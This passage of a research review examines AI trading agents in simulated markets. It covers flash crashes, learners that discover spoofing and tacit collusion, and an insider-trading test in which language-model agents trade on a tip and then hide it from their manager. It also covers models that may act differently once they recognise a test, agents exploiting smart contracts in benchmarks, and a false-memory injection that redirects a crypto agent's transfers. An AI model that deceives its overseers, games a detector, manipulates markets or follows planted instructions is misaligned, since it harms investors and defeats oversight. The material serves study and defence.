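| Second-source rule | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze and loss limit | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The second-source rule stopped the false headline completely but did not help when the agents reacted to prices. It also depends on the second source being independent. When the researchers let the false story past the rule for half of 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs, close to the result for 200 unprotected agents. The loss limit took effect too late in some headline runs because the agents sold before they had lost anything.

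A loss limit halts the agent, whereas a stop-loss order sells its position. A stop-loss limits a single investor's risk, but when several hundred investors use the same one, their sales can wipe out one another's investments. When Wang and Saxena used stop-losses at the same 3% threshold, 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price down by more than half. The first forced sales pushed other agents past their own thresholds, which triggered more sales. The order freeze couldn't prevent these sales because the stop-losses bypassed it.

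The freeze can trigger when there is no shock. The random noise is about one cent a second, so a fall of around 23 cents in a minute should be enough to trigger it, and two agents that sell 300 shares in quick succession can cause that. In an hour without a shock, the freeze halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. With the freeze and the loss limit together, Gemini's agents traded less than half as much, although much of that reduction came from the cap on positions. A higher trigger reduced false halts.

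Such a halt could trap investors when bad news is true, so the researchers also tested a genuine 8% fall in the share's value. Without safeguards, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners ended 4 to 6 percentage points behind investors who held their shares. With the freeze and the loss limit, the price settled almost exactly at the new value.

American exchanges have their own trading pause for shares in large companies, called Limit Up-Limit Down. In the simulated version, the price can't go more than 5% above or below its average over the previous five minutes, and trading stops for five minutes if the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds. The pause didn't start in any of 300 runs with the false headline and 200 or 400 agents, or in any of 1,500 runs with the old hoaxes.

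A crash can fail to trigger the pause because the five-minute average falls along with the price. For example, if the price falls from $100 by $2 a minute for four minutes, it ends at $92. By then the average has dropped to $96.80, so the price is still just above the limit of $91.96, which is 5% below the average. The pause did start in the 2010-style crash, about twice per run, and it reduced the deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents from 17.3% to 12.9%, though it helped less than the safeguards attached to the agents.

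Those safeguards worked so well partly because every agent had them. The failures of the second-source rule suggest that a few hundred unprotected agents could still crash this market, even if all the others stopped in time.

### How much depends on the assumptions

In tests with the DeepSeek agents, Wang and Saxena changed one setting at a time. The results below show how often the false headline caused a flash crash and how deep the 2010-style crash was with 400 agents.

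| Setting | Headline, 200 agents | Headline, 400 agents | 2010-style crash, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main setting | 93% | 100% | 17.3% |
| Decisions every 60 seconds | 100% | 100% | 35.9% |
| Half as many value traders | 100% | 100% | 31.6% |
| Twice as many value traders | 0% | 100% | 8.6% |
| Liquidity doesn't thin | 0% | 100% | 13.4% |
| Headline reaches half the agents | 0% | 100% | 17.3% |
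| Each agent has its own cycle of 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% | 13.3% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% | 12.8% |
| Five investor personalities | 4% | 100% | 14.1% |

The row with different decision cycles matters most because real agents check the market at different intervals, some every minute and others every hour. Their sales would therefore spread out and give buyers time to respond. In that setting, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, and it took 600 to bring the figure back to 97%.

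Splitting each agent's sale into four equal orders also helped. With split orders, 200 agents never caused a crash, though 400 always did. Faster agents made the 2010-style crash worse because they sold sooner as the price fell. This is a problem for developers who hope faster models will make trading agents safer.

When the agents were given different personalities, those told to be patient investors often held after the headline, but those told to follow trends sold whenever the price fell. As a result, 400 Luna agents that had been harmless when they all shared one prompt turned the selling program into a flash crash in every run.

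The number of agents needed to cause a crash also grows with the depth of the market. In markets two, five and ten times as deep, about 600, 1,500 and 3,000 agents, respectively, were enough in at least 96% of runs. The researchers compare the 1,500 agents with 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts.

That comparison makes a crash look easier to cause than it is. Each simulated agent holds $30,000 of a single stock, while Robinhood's agentic accounts contain about $1,700 on average. The 1,500 agents would together hold $45 million, nearly a fifth of the roughly $250 million in all the Robinhood accounts. Even the 400 agents in the basic, thinly traded market hold as much as 7,000 average accounts would if each put all its money into the same stock.

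The price rule may also exaggerate the danger. In this market, selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowers the price by about $2.50, while selling them over four minutes lowers it by about $6.25. Nigmatulin and colleagues rely on evidence that the impact of a large order in a real market does not depend on how long the order takes to complete. If that held here and the square-root rule applied, a 5% fall would require selling about (5 / 2.6)² × 120,000 shares, which would take nearly 1,500 agents instead of 200. However, the square-root rule comes from ordinary institutional orders and may fail in a panic, when buyers disappear.

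Another assumption, that the simulated value traders always know the share is worth $100, works in the opposite direction. They recognise the headline as false at once and buy. When the Emulex release appeared, human investors believed it too. Buyers who don't know whether a story is true may wait, which could make a crash more likely. In the experiment, every run with 200 agents crashed when there were half as many value traders.

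Wang and Saxena accept that their agent counts describe a thinly traded share, and suggest fitting ABIDES to a particular share's order book to get counts for that share. They also based each decision probability on only nine answers. When they resampled those answers, the 2010-style crash with 400 DeepSeek agents stayed between 15.8% and 18.1%, but the proportion of crashes that 800 Gemini agents caused after the selling program ranged from 0% to 100%. The Gemini finding is therefore much weaker than the DeepSeek one.

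There is good evidence that many small accounts can have the effect of one large seller when they react the same way to news or falling prices, and that a halt outside the model stops this. The same evidence is a poor basis for estimating how many agents would crash a particular real share.

### Markets in which language models make every trade

In this experiment, a program makes the agents' decisions during the simulated hour. It looks up how often a model sold in a similar situation and uses that frequency to draw each decision at random. Lopez-Lira, first author of *The Memorization Problem*, has instead simulated markets in which language models do the trading. These models can respond to situations that nobody measured beforehand, including price changes caused by their own orders.

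The main drawback is the number of model calls. With 400 agents each making a decision every four minutes, one simulated hour takes 6,000 calls, and repeating it with 50 seeds takes 300,000. A tester would have to make that many calls again for each safeguard and each change of setting. Wang and Saxena could run their many comparisons because the lookup table needs no new calls.

The lookup-table shortcut was checked once, with 10,003 live calls to Luna during the ten minutes after the headline. With 200 agents the market crashed in nine of ten runs, the same as with the lookup table, and with 400 it crashed in all five. This supports the main result but is weaker evidence about DeepSeek's agents, which sell because the price is falling and so depend much more on the feedback between their sales and their next decisions.

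The two kinds of simulation also had different aims. As Wang and Saxena describe it, Lopez-Lira's work simulates LLM traders but includes no attacker and doesn't focus on how the traders cope with market stress. Wang and Saxena also cite Ross and colleagues, who gave LLM traders the same misleading commentary in a simulated market. The traders mispriced the asset together, and the more capable models behaved more alike. If that holds generally, replacing models with more capable ones could make crowding worse.

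Wang and Saxena found no study of how much prices shift when an attacker controls one LLM agent and the other traders are also LLM agents. They propose building a simulator with a realistic exchange, several different models and a controlled share of compromised agents.

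## Simulations in which the agent manipulates, colludes or breaks rules

A trading agent can also cheat, for example by spoofing, colluding with a rival or trading on inside information. Researchers look for this misconduct in simulations.

The meaning of a result depends on how the misconduct got into the simulation. Some researchers write the manipulator's strategy to see how the market responds, and others reward an agent for behaving like a manipulator. The most worrying experiments for an agent's owner are those in which researchers reward only profit and the agent manipulates the market anyway.

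### How profit alone can lead to manipulation

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, without a language model. The learner tries out actions, receives rewards and gradually favours the actions that have paid best. One common method, Q-learning, estimates what each action is worth in each situation:

value of an action = immediate reward + γ × expected value of the next situation

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because of the second term, an action that earns nothing immediately can still be worth taking if it leads to later rewards.

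Suppose a learner owns shares that it can sell now for a profit of $100. It could also place a large buy order first, which costs $1 in fees. Other traders take the order as a sign of demand, and the later sale makes $181 on average, allowing for the times when somebody fills the buy order. Without discounting, placing the buy order is worth −$1 + $181 = $180. This is more than the $100 from selling now, so after enough trials the learner will spoof (place the buy order, sell its shares and cancel the order) without any notion of deceit.

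Its owner could subtract a penalty of $500 whenever a detector flags the trades. Whether this works depends on the detector:

| Spoofing flagged | Honest trading flagged | Average reward for spoofing | Average reward for honest trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No penalty | $180 | $100 |
| 10% | 0% | $130 | $100 |
| 50% | 0% | −$70 | $100 |
| 50% | 40% | −$70 | −$100 |

Honest trading pays better than spoofing only if the difference between the two flagging rates, multiplied by the penalty, is more than $80. In the last row, the learner would do best not to trade.

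Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020), in *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets*, also found that an investor who can place fake buy orders while selling a position spoofs less as the fine rises, and that a large enough fine makes it best not to spoof at all. Their model gives the investor the option to spoof, so it doesn't address whether a learning agent would discover spoofing.

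### Spoofing in simulated order books

Spoofing works only if other traders use information from the order book. Wang and Wellman built an early simulation of spoofing in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, and Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) developed it in a longer article with the same main title. The researchers wrote the spoofer's strategy, so manipulation was built into both simulations.

Some traders in this market ignore the order book and set prices from their own estimates of the share's value. Others use recent orders to predict which prices will attract a trade. The spoofer keeps large buy orders just below the best bid to mislead the second group.

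Wang and colleagues simulated hundreds of combinations of strategies and looked for stable ones, in which no trader would gain by switching. In a range of markets without a spoofer, traders chose to learn from the order book, which made prices more accurate and increased the traders' combined gains. When they added a spoofer, fewer traders learned from the book, but some still did, so spoofing continued to work and the combined gains fell. A market can therefore remain vulnerable to spoofing even when every trader responds sensibly to the risk.

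They also tested two defences. An exchange could hide the prices nearest the middle of the book from everyone, which makes it harder to place convincing fake orders. A spoofer could probe for the hidden prices, but the effort and risk outweighed the gains. Hiding prices helped only under certain market conditions. Traders could also ignore orders at the prices where spoofers usually place them. Both defences discard some genuine information.

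Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, asked whether an algorithm would come up with spoofing by itself. They modelled a market maker, a trader who offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices. Her algorithm maximises her wealth minus a penalty for holding too many shares. It has no action labelled as spoofing, so any manipulation emerges from ordinary orders placed in a particular sequence.

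The algorithm sees how many shares it holds and how far the book leans to one side:

imbalance = (volume at best bid − volume at best ask) / (volume at best bid + volume at best ask)

With 300 shares on each side, the imbalance is 0. An extra buy order for 900 shares raises it to (1,200 − 300) / 1,500 = 0.6, and the researchers call anything above one third buy-heavy. In Nasdaq data for April 2023, immediate buy orders for Apple shares arrived about nine times as often when the book was buy-heavy as when it was sell-heavy. A seller is therefore more likely to find a buyer in a buy-heavy book, which gives the algorithm a reason to make the book look buy-heavy.

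Cartea and colleagues derived the conditions under which the best strategy includes spoofing, so their result applies to any algorithm that finds that strategy, not just to one they trained. Every share they examined met the conditions at some level of the penalty on holdings. An algorithm using this strategy spoofs more when the penalty is low, because the main risk of a fake order is that somebody fills it. It spoofs less when the gap between the best bid and offer is narrow.

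The Nasdaq data show how traders respond to imbalances in general, and the researchers assumed that traders respond in much the same way to fake ones. They relaxed this assumption by letting some spoof orders fail to create an imbalance in the order book, and the conditions still held as long as the orders had a meaningful effect. But if traders stopped trusting the book, as some did in the simulations by Wang and colleagues, spoofing would be less profitable.

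Sometimes having the large order filled even raises the algorithm's expected profit, because it can unwind the position quickly. A detector that looks only for cancelled orders would miss this, and a law that defines spoofing by the intention to cancel might not cover it. When two market makers' algorithms were trained together in the same market, they learned to coordinate, with one taking advantage of the other's spoofing. Algorithms trained separately in advance sometimes interfered with each other.

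### Training an agent not to spoof

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) trained a learning agent in the ABIDES simulator. The market had 1,000 traders who relied on their own valuations and ten fast traders who watched the order book. The agent could buy at once, offer to buy slightly below the current price, cancel its orders, sell or wait. Its reward was its profit minus a small fee for each message to the exchange.

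Byrd wrote a spoofing program and trained a neural network to recognise its sequences of 20 actions. The network gives each sequence a score from 0 to 1. He used the score in two ways to discourage the learner from spoofing. The first method multiplies the profit from a successful trade by one minus the score, so a $180 profit with a score of 0.755 counts as $44. The second scores each possible action before the learner chooses and makes it less likely to choose suspicious ones.

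| Agent | Average detector score | Agent's profit per day | Result of the order-book traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest program | 0.000 | $517 | −$1,654 |
| Spoofing program | 0.842 | $48,627 | −$158,853 |
| Learner that can't cancel orders | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Learner rewarded for profit alone | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Learner with reduced reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Learner with suspicious actions made less likely | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

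The learner rewarded for profit alone discovered spoofing without Byrd steering it there. It also had rare but very large losses, probably when other traders filled its fake orders. Its average profit was about $24,000 a day when Byrd set its offers to buy at 750 shares, and $121,000 when he set them at 1,500. A limit on order size may therefore reduce the incentive to spoof, though the incentive remained at the sizes he tested.

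Byrd concludes that the last two learners made good profits without spoofing, but the table leaves room for doubt. Their detector scores were at least 90% lower than the unrestricted learner's, but their profits were only about two-thirds lower. The order-book traders also lost about 50 times as much alongside these two learners as they did alongside the honest program. The learners may have found honest strategies that the simpler programs lacked, or forms of manipulation that the detector didn't recognise.

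Byrd used the same detector to train the learners and to grade them, so the grades can't settle the question. The detector's only inputs were whether the agent placed or cancelled an order and whether the order was to buy or sell, which was enough to recognise Byrd's own spoofing program. Byrd accepts that this method can prevent only the behaviour the detector recognises. A second detector, built from other examples and not used in training, would provide a better test.

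### A manipulator rewarded for trading often

Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, took a different approach and rewarded the behaviour they wanted to study. They trained three kinds of learner on hourly prices of the cryptocurrencies AAVE, ETC and SUI from March 2024 to February 2026. One maximises return adjusted for risk, one follows trends, and the "manipulator" receives a bonus for changing its position:

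reward = (return on position − c × change in position) / volatility − stress penalty + κ × change in position

Here c is the cost of trading and κ is the size of the bonus. If trading costs 0.1% and hourly volatility is 1%, close to the actual figure for these coins, the cost counts as 0.1 per unit of change. The manipulator then gains from trading back and forth whenever κ is above 0.1, even if the price doesn't move.

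Aldridge and colleagues use frequent trading to represent front-running (trading ahead of someone else's order) and wash trading (trading with oneself to make a market look busy). Their manipulator can do neither, because it trades alone at recorded prices that its orders don't change, so frequent trading is only a rough stand-in.

The manipulator had the fewest hours with a loss above 2%, but these hours came in the longest unbroken stretches. The trend follower had more such hours, but in shorter stretches. These are losses in the agents' own accounts, so they don't show that manipulation prolongs a crisis in the market. The paper also describes the training in two different ways, with one passage describing averages over five random seeds and others describing a single training run for each set-up and a visual inspection of the charts.

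Aldridge and colleagues call the results motivating evidence, and their advice to regulators, such as monitoring unusual turnover more closely, is conditional on further tests. They propose putting all three agents in one simulated order book, which would give the manipulator other agents to mislead.

### Collusion without communication

Traders can also harm a market without deceiving anyone. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied speculators with private information about a share's value. A speculator who buys heavily pushes up the price and reveals what she knows. The speculators would earn more as a group if each bought sparingly, but each is tempted to buy a little more than the others.

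When reinforcement learners replaced the speculators, they learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have by competing. This collusion emerged without agreement, communication or intent. It also made the market less liquid and its prices less informative, according to slides that Goldstein (2026) presented to a European Central Bank forum.

Dou and colleagues identify two mechanisms, and the amount of random noise in the market determines which one operates. With little noise, the learners adopt price-trigger strategies, a mechanism Goldstein labels "artificial intelligence". Each learner trades cautiously as long as it can infer from the price that the others are doing the same. If the price moves too far, it trades aggressively for a while, which makes it unprofitable for any of them to stop trading cautiously.

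When there is a lot of noise, agents can no longer tell from the price who broke the truce, and collusion comes from a learning error that Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". Suppose cautious buying always earns $8, while heavy buying earns $10 on average with a standard deviation of $100. After three attempts, the average from heavy buying is below $8 nearly half the time. An agent that then gives up on heavy buying never finds out that it was unlucky, whereas one with a lucky start keeps buying heavily and corrects its estimate. If enough agents give up too early, they all trade cautiously.

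A tester could tell the two mechanisms apart by forcing one learner to buy heavily for a single round and seeing whether the others retaliate. Retaliation would point to a price-trigger strategy. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) addresses enforcement in language models trained by reinforcement learning to trade.

The same three economists have also studied learners that plan ahead, in work that Goldstein dates to 2025. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) introduced this work to a wider audience in October. The model in Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* includes investors who buy after prices rise and arbitrageurs with limited means to trade against mispricing.

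Suppose a share is worth $100 and two speculators buy it together, pushing the price to $104. Trend followers see the rise and buy too, pushing the price to $110. The speculators then sell as the price falls back to $100. If they bought at an average of $102 and sold at an average of $106, they made $4 a share, mostly at the expense of traders who bought near the top. A speculator acting alone might not have moved the price enough to attract the trend followers.

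Goldstein reports that planning learners learn to coordinate in this way, first creating a bubble and then a crash-like reversal. Goldstein assumes the presence of trend followers and limits on arbitrage, but the coordination emerges from learning. Some LLM agents would fit the role of victim well, such as those that Wang and Saxena prompted to follow trends.

### The insider-trading scenario

A language model can break a rule without being trained on trading profits. In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 act as an investment manager called Alpha at a simulated firm under pressure to perform. A colleague gave it a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 bought the shares and then left the tip out of its report to its manager. Nobody had told it to lie, but the researchers had made breaking the rule profitable. How often it traded on the tip depended strongly on whether its instructions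 encouraged profit or discouraged misconduct.

In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the scenario with seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from the Llama, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. They compared a single agent with a team of three, in which one agent gathers information, another recommends a trade, and the third decides and reports to the manager. They varied the instructions from ethical to ruthless, created five kinds of pressure, and ran every combination 100 times, for a total of 14,000 single-agent runs and 14,000 team runs.

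| | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hid the tip in the report, if it had traded | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept hiding it when the manager asked, if the report had hidden it | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three, as a share of all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

The last row is the product of the other three. Teams deceived the manager twice as often almost entirely because they traded on the tip twice as often. Once an agent had traded, concealment was about equally likely in both arrangements.

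The design may explain part of that difference. The first team member's role includes passing on private as well as public market signals, so handing over the tip is part of its job. A fairer comparison would give the single agent the same instruction. Five of the seven models are versions of Llama or were built on it, so the sample is less varied than it looks.

Pressure and instructions both affected the agents' behavior. When the scenario involved an existential threat, teams traded on the tip in 95.6% of runs, compared with 41.5% for single agents. Even with ethical instructions, teams under that threat kept deceiving the manager in 80% of runs.

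Onyame and colleagues then trained the models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading. This lowered persistent deception from 62% to 30% in teams and from 31% to 16% in single agents. Each model then wrote its own answers and learned to match the word probabilities of a small model already trained for honesty, which lowered deception further, to 15% in teams and 6% in single agents. But in one test of a small Llama team with a high risk of being caught, deception was slightly higher after this second step than after the first. Still, these results are stronger evidence than Byrd's that training can reduce misconduct, because the models never trained on the scenario or against the judge that later graded them.

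Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, studied why newer open models conceal the tip, using Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. He measured how strongly each model favoured a false answer before it chose an answer. Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher when the manager didn't already know about the tip than when she did, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. This suggests that the models were responding partly to whether the lie could mislead her. But when he phrased the question negatively, the difference fell to 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen.

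The models concealed the tip much more readily when the prompt suggested doing so. Adding the tactic to a prompt that gave only a motive for concealment raised the preference for concealing by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Shkolnikov argues that the scenario therefore can't show that a model has a deceptive aim of its own. This affects the remedy, because changing the prompt may be enough if the behaviour comes from the assigned role.

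Neither study tested the commercial models that customers can connect to their brokerage accounts. *DecepEval* (2026) also criticises the original scenario and other tests for examining specific pressures within a single task. The percentages are not estimates of how often a deployed agent would trade on a tip.

### When a model recognises the test

Byrd's learner can't recognise a test, because its only inputs are a few yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it owns shares. A language model is given the whole scenario and may recognise that it looks artificial. The model could then behave better than it would with a real account, or act out the role the scenario seems to call for.

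The insider-trading scenario is especially easy for a model to recognise. It has been public since 2023, and Shkolnikov kept the original names of the firm, trader, manager and colleague to make his experiment a replication. A newer model's training data may include descriptions of the scenario, much as Gemini's appeared to include the false Associated Press tweet.

One of Shkolnikov's experiments bears on this question indirectly. He told the models that Alpha and its portfolio were fictional and that their own performance was scored separately. He then set the two goals against each other, for example by making concealment protect Alpha's gains but lower the model's score. The model's own score shifted the preference for concealment by about 6 points for Gemma and 11 for Qwen, while Alpha's gains shifted it by about 1 and 3. The models evidently responded to information about how they were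 scored. Shkolnikov treats the comparison as exploratory, partly because the two stakes weren't equivalent. The models were also told that the story was fictional, so the experiment doesn't show how they would behave if they worked that out themselves.

A tester could run the scenario both with the published names and in a newly written version with the same facts. If the rates of rule-breaking differ, memory of the original is a likely cause. The tester could also check how often the model's written reasoning mentions a test. Suppose the model mentions one in 20% of runs, and breaks the rule in 5% of those runs and 30% of the others, for an overall rate of 25%. If recognising the test caused the lower rate, the rate with a real account would be closer to 30%, or higher still if the model sometimes recognises a test without writing so. But the model may mention a test mostly when the prompt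 makes the rule very obvious, in which case it might have obeyed anyway.

### How a detector's errors change the count

Byrd used a neural network to recognise spoofing, and Onyame and colleagues used another language model to classify trades and reports. Both kinds of judge make mistakes, which affect the reported rate as follows:

reported rate = true rate × share of violations caught + (1 − true rate) × share of innocent cases flagged

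If a judge catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of innocent cases, it will report a true violation rate of 62% as 61%, but a true rate of 3% as almost 8%. Such a judge can show that a model often breaks a rule, but not that a safeguard has nearly eliminated the problem. The best result Onyame and colleagues report is 3% persistent deception for teams, so their judge can't have wrongly flagged much more than 3% of innocent cases in that test, though it could still have missed subtler lies.

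When violations are rarer, a larger share of a detector's flags are false. In Byrd's test data, 3.2% of sequences came from the spoofing program. One version of his detector, which looked only at whether orders were to buy or sell, missed 18 of about 17,000 spoofing sequences and wrongly flagged 3,411 honest ones, so 17% of its flags were false. If only 0.1% of sequences were spoofing, the same error rates would make 87% of its flags false. The version he finally used wrongly flagged 36 honest sequences, and about 7% of its flags would be false if 0.1% of sequences were spoofing.

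Those error rates apply to the kind of spoofing the detector was built to recognise. Training a learner against the detector rewards it for finding other kinds that the detector misses. Suppose the learner still manipulates 1,000 times, but in ways the detector catches only 10% of the time. The detector's count falls from about 1,000 to 100, so the training appears to have removed 90% of the manipulation even though the learner manipulates as often as before.

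## Copied blockchains as test markets

The designer of a simulated market has to guess how the market works and who trades in it. Crypto markets remove some of that guesswork. A blockchain is a shared public ledger, and many crypto exchanges and lenders run on one as smart contracts, programs that hold customers' money and move it according to fixed rules. Anyone can read the balances and run the same programs. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) explains that every computer that starts from the same state of the Ethereum blockchain and processes the same transactions in the same order gets the same result. A tester can therefore copy the ledger and run a working exchange on her own computer. Outsiders can't copy a stock exchange this way because its software and its members' accounts are private.

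### One run on a copied chain

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues introduced SCONE-bench, which measures how much money agents could steal through flaws in smart contracts. They built it in a research programme run with the AI company Anthropic. Each test goes through these steps:

1. A program copies the blockchain as it stood at a chosen block (a batch of transactions) and runs the copy in isolation.
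2. The agent receives the target contract's code and balances, along with 1,000,000 pretend units of the chain's own currency, such as ether.
3. The agent has 60 minutes to study the contract and try out transactions on the copy.
4. The program runs the agent's final script and checks whether its balance has grown by at least 0.1 units.
5. The tester discards the copy and makes a new one for the next run.

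To test whether a trading agent is vulnerable to a false report, a tester could run it several times from the same block with the report in its inputs and several times without it, then compare the final balances.

Prices on the copy respond to the agent's orders, unlike those in a historical replay. Many blockchain exchanges have no order book. They hold a pool of two currencies and set the price with a rule such as:

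ether in the pool × dollars in the pool = a constant

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ether and $2 million in a coin pegged to the dollar, so the price is $2,000 per ether. If an agent sells 50 ether to the pool, the exchange's pricing rule leaves the pool with 1,050 ether and $1,904,762. The agent receives the other $95,238, or about $1,905 per ether before fees, and the price falls to $1,814. The copied blockchain calculates this price impact exactly because it runs the exchange's own program.

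### Agents that look for flaws in contracts

The main studies test agents' ability to steal rather than to trade. Their results still matter to owners of trading agents, who could lose money if an agent puts it into a flawed contract. An agent told only to maximise profit might also exploit such a flaw.

SCONE-bench contains 405 contracts that attackers robbed between 2020 and 2025. With up to eight attempts per contract, ten models together exploited 207 (51%) and took $550 million in simulated funds. To check whether the models were relying on memory, Xiao and colleagues looked separately at contracts attacked after the models' training data ended. There were 34 of these, according to CyberInsider, and three of the models together exploited 19 (56%), worth up to $4.6 million. The success rate didn't fall, so memory probably isn't the main explanation, although the newer contracts may have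 been easier to exploit.

Two contracts accounted for 92% of the $4.6 million total. Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of the 20 contracts it could be fairly tested on and took $3.7 million, of which $3.5 million came from one contract. GPT-5 took only $1.1 million from that contract because it attacked fewer of the pools that held the flawed token. A count of successes would score the two models equally on that contract.

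*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) updated the benchmark with 12 attacks from 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, compared with about $20 million for the next-best model. The rise from $4.6 million to $35 million doesn't measure progress, because the two sets contain different contracts holding different amounts of money.

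EVMbench, from OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm, tests whether agents can find, fix and exploit flaws that human auditors had reported. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) lists 117 flaws and an exploitation score of 71% for GPT-5.3-Codex, compared with 33% for GPT-5, released six months earlier. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* gives the launch figures as 120 flaws and 72%. The agents act on a new private chain, not a copy of a live one, and some of the contracts are stand-ins for real ones.

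When Peng and colleagues reran the exploitation tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex scored between 41% and 50%, depending on how much reasoning they allowed it. The tasks contain only 24 flaws, so a few lucky or unlucky runs can change the score considerably. OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm that sells audits, reported that at least four of the flaws in the benchmark can't be exploited. An agent that correctly ignores one of them loses a point on detection.

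Peng and colleagues then used true copies of live chains, each taken one block before a real attack. They chose 22 attacks that happened after mid-February 2026 and gave five agents up to six hours on each. None of the 110 attempts made a profit, although the agent that was best at detection had identified 13 of the 20 flaws it was graded on. In these real cases, agents often found the flaw but couldn't put together the loans, approvals and trades needed to profit from it, whereas EVMbench had concluded that finding a flaw is the main obstacle.

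| Test | Where the agent acted | Targets | Best single model's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Copy of a live chain | 20 contracts robbed after June 2025 | 65% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Copy of a live chain | 12 contracts robbed in 2026 | 100% |
| OpenAI | New private chain | Flaws from audits | 71% |
| Peng and colleagues, EVMbench tasks | New private chain | 24 flaws from audits | 61% |
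| Peng and colleagues, real attacks | Copy of a live chain | 22 contracts robbed in 2026 | 0% |

The targets or the set-up must account for much of the difference between the zero and SCONE-bench's results. Weaker models can't explain it, because Opus 4.5 is older than all five models in that test and had exploited 65% of its targets in SCONE-bench. SCONE-bench gave the agents eight attempts, a huge starting balance and a tool that finds the best route for exchanging one token for another, whereas Peng and colleagues made the agents obtain the tokens they needed. Help like SCONE-bench's can matter a great deal. In one of EVMbench's own experiments, hints raised an agent's exploitation score from 65% to 96%. The zero is therefore weak evidence that a contract is safe.

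### Why profit on a copy may not carry over

A copy preserves the contracts' rules and every account's balance, but not the people and programs that control those accounts. After the agent sells 50 ether in the example above, the price on the copy stays at $1,814. On the live chain, other traders would buy the cheap ether and sell it elsewhere, which would soon push the price back towards $2,000. If the agent then sold another 50 ether, it would receive $86,580 on the copy and about $95,000 on the live chain, so in this case the copy understates what the agent would earn.

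More often, trading looks too profitable because the copy has no rival traders. Suppose ether rises to $2,100 on other exchanges after the tester makes the copy. An agent that reads current prices can buy 10 ether from the copied pool for $20,202 and value them at $21,000. On the live chain, another trader would probably have taken that profit first. The tester could avoid the mismatch by freezing the agent's prices and news at the moment of copying, but then she couldn't test how the agent responds to later events. Contracts that rely on outside price reports also stop receiving them on a copy.

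Traders on a live chain also compete over the order of transactions. Pending transactions are often visible before they go into a block, and a rival can pay to have hers processed first. Suppose the agent wants to buy 50 ether from the original pool, which would cost $105,263 on the copy. A rival who sees the order buys 20 ether first for $40,816, so the agent has to pay $109,721. The rival then sells her 20 ether for $45,274. Her gain of about $4,458 equals the extra amount the agent paid. EVMbench doesn't test for this either, since OpenAI lists behaviour that depends on precise timing as out of scope.

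A thief faces similar competition, because a rival can copy a profitable attack and pay to go first, or find the same flaw independently. Xiao and colleagues saw independent discovery happen when they searched copies of 2,849 recently launched contracts for new flaws. Their agents found two, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218.

Other people soon acted on both flaws. While the researchers were arranging to protect the money at risk from the larger flaw, an anonymous white-hat hacker (someone who breaks into systems to protect them) recovered it and returned it to its owners. Four days after the agents found the smaller flaw, a thief used it to take about $1,000. An attacker who tried to exploit either flaw but didn't reach the money first would have lost money overall.

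A flaw's value also depends on the date of the copy. The larger flaw was worth about $2,500 in October 2025, but would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was available to take. SCONE-bench's main results also leave out the cost of searching, because thieves had already robbed all of its target contracts. Xiao and colleagues accept that they can't calculate an attacker's profit from these results, yet they call the $4.6 million a "concrete lower bound" on the economic harm agents could cause. That seems too strong, since an agent would have had to reach each contract before the real thief did.

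Two features of SCONE-bench inflate its results less than they appear to. Counting the best of eight attempts is reasonable because a real attacker can also rehearse on a copy of the chain and send only the best version to the live one. Few attackers have the starting balance of a million ether, worth about $1.9 billion at March 2025 prices, but flash loans can supply part of it when the whole attack fits into one transaction. Some blockchain lenders offer these loans without collateral if the borrower repays within the same transaction.

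### False memories in crypto agents

A theft from an agent's wallet depends much less on other traders, because a transfer to the thief's address doesn't involve a market price. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) studied such thefts in ElizaOS, an open-source system whose bots managed more than $25 million in total. The experiments mostly used public test networks, where the currency has no value, and a simulated benchmark. None of them used a copied chain.

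The researchers first planted a request for money in a reply on the social network X. The agent sent 0.001 ether to the attacker's address, and did so again on the main Ethereum network with real money. They stopped this attack by marking outside text as data and telling the model not to follow instructions in it.

The same defence failed against a false memory. ElizaOS kept its conversations with all users in one database and consulted them when it made decisions. A message on the chat service Discord left a false record in that database. When a different user later used X to ask the agent to transfer ether, the agent sent it to the attacker. The user's request was genuine, so checking it for suspicious instructions wouldn't have helped.

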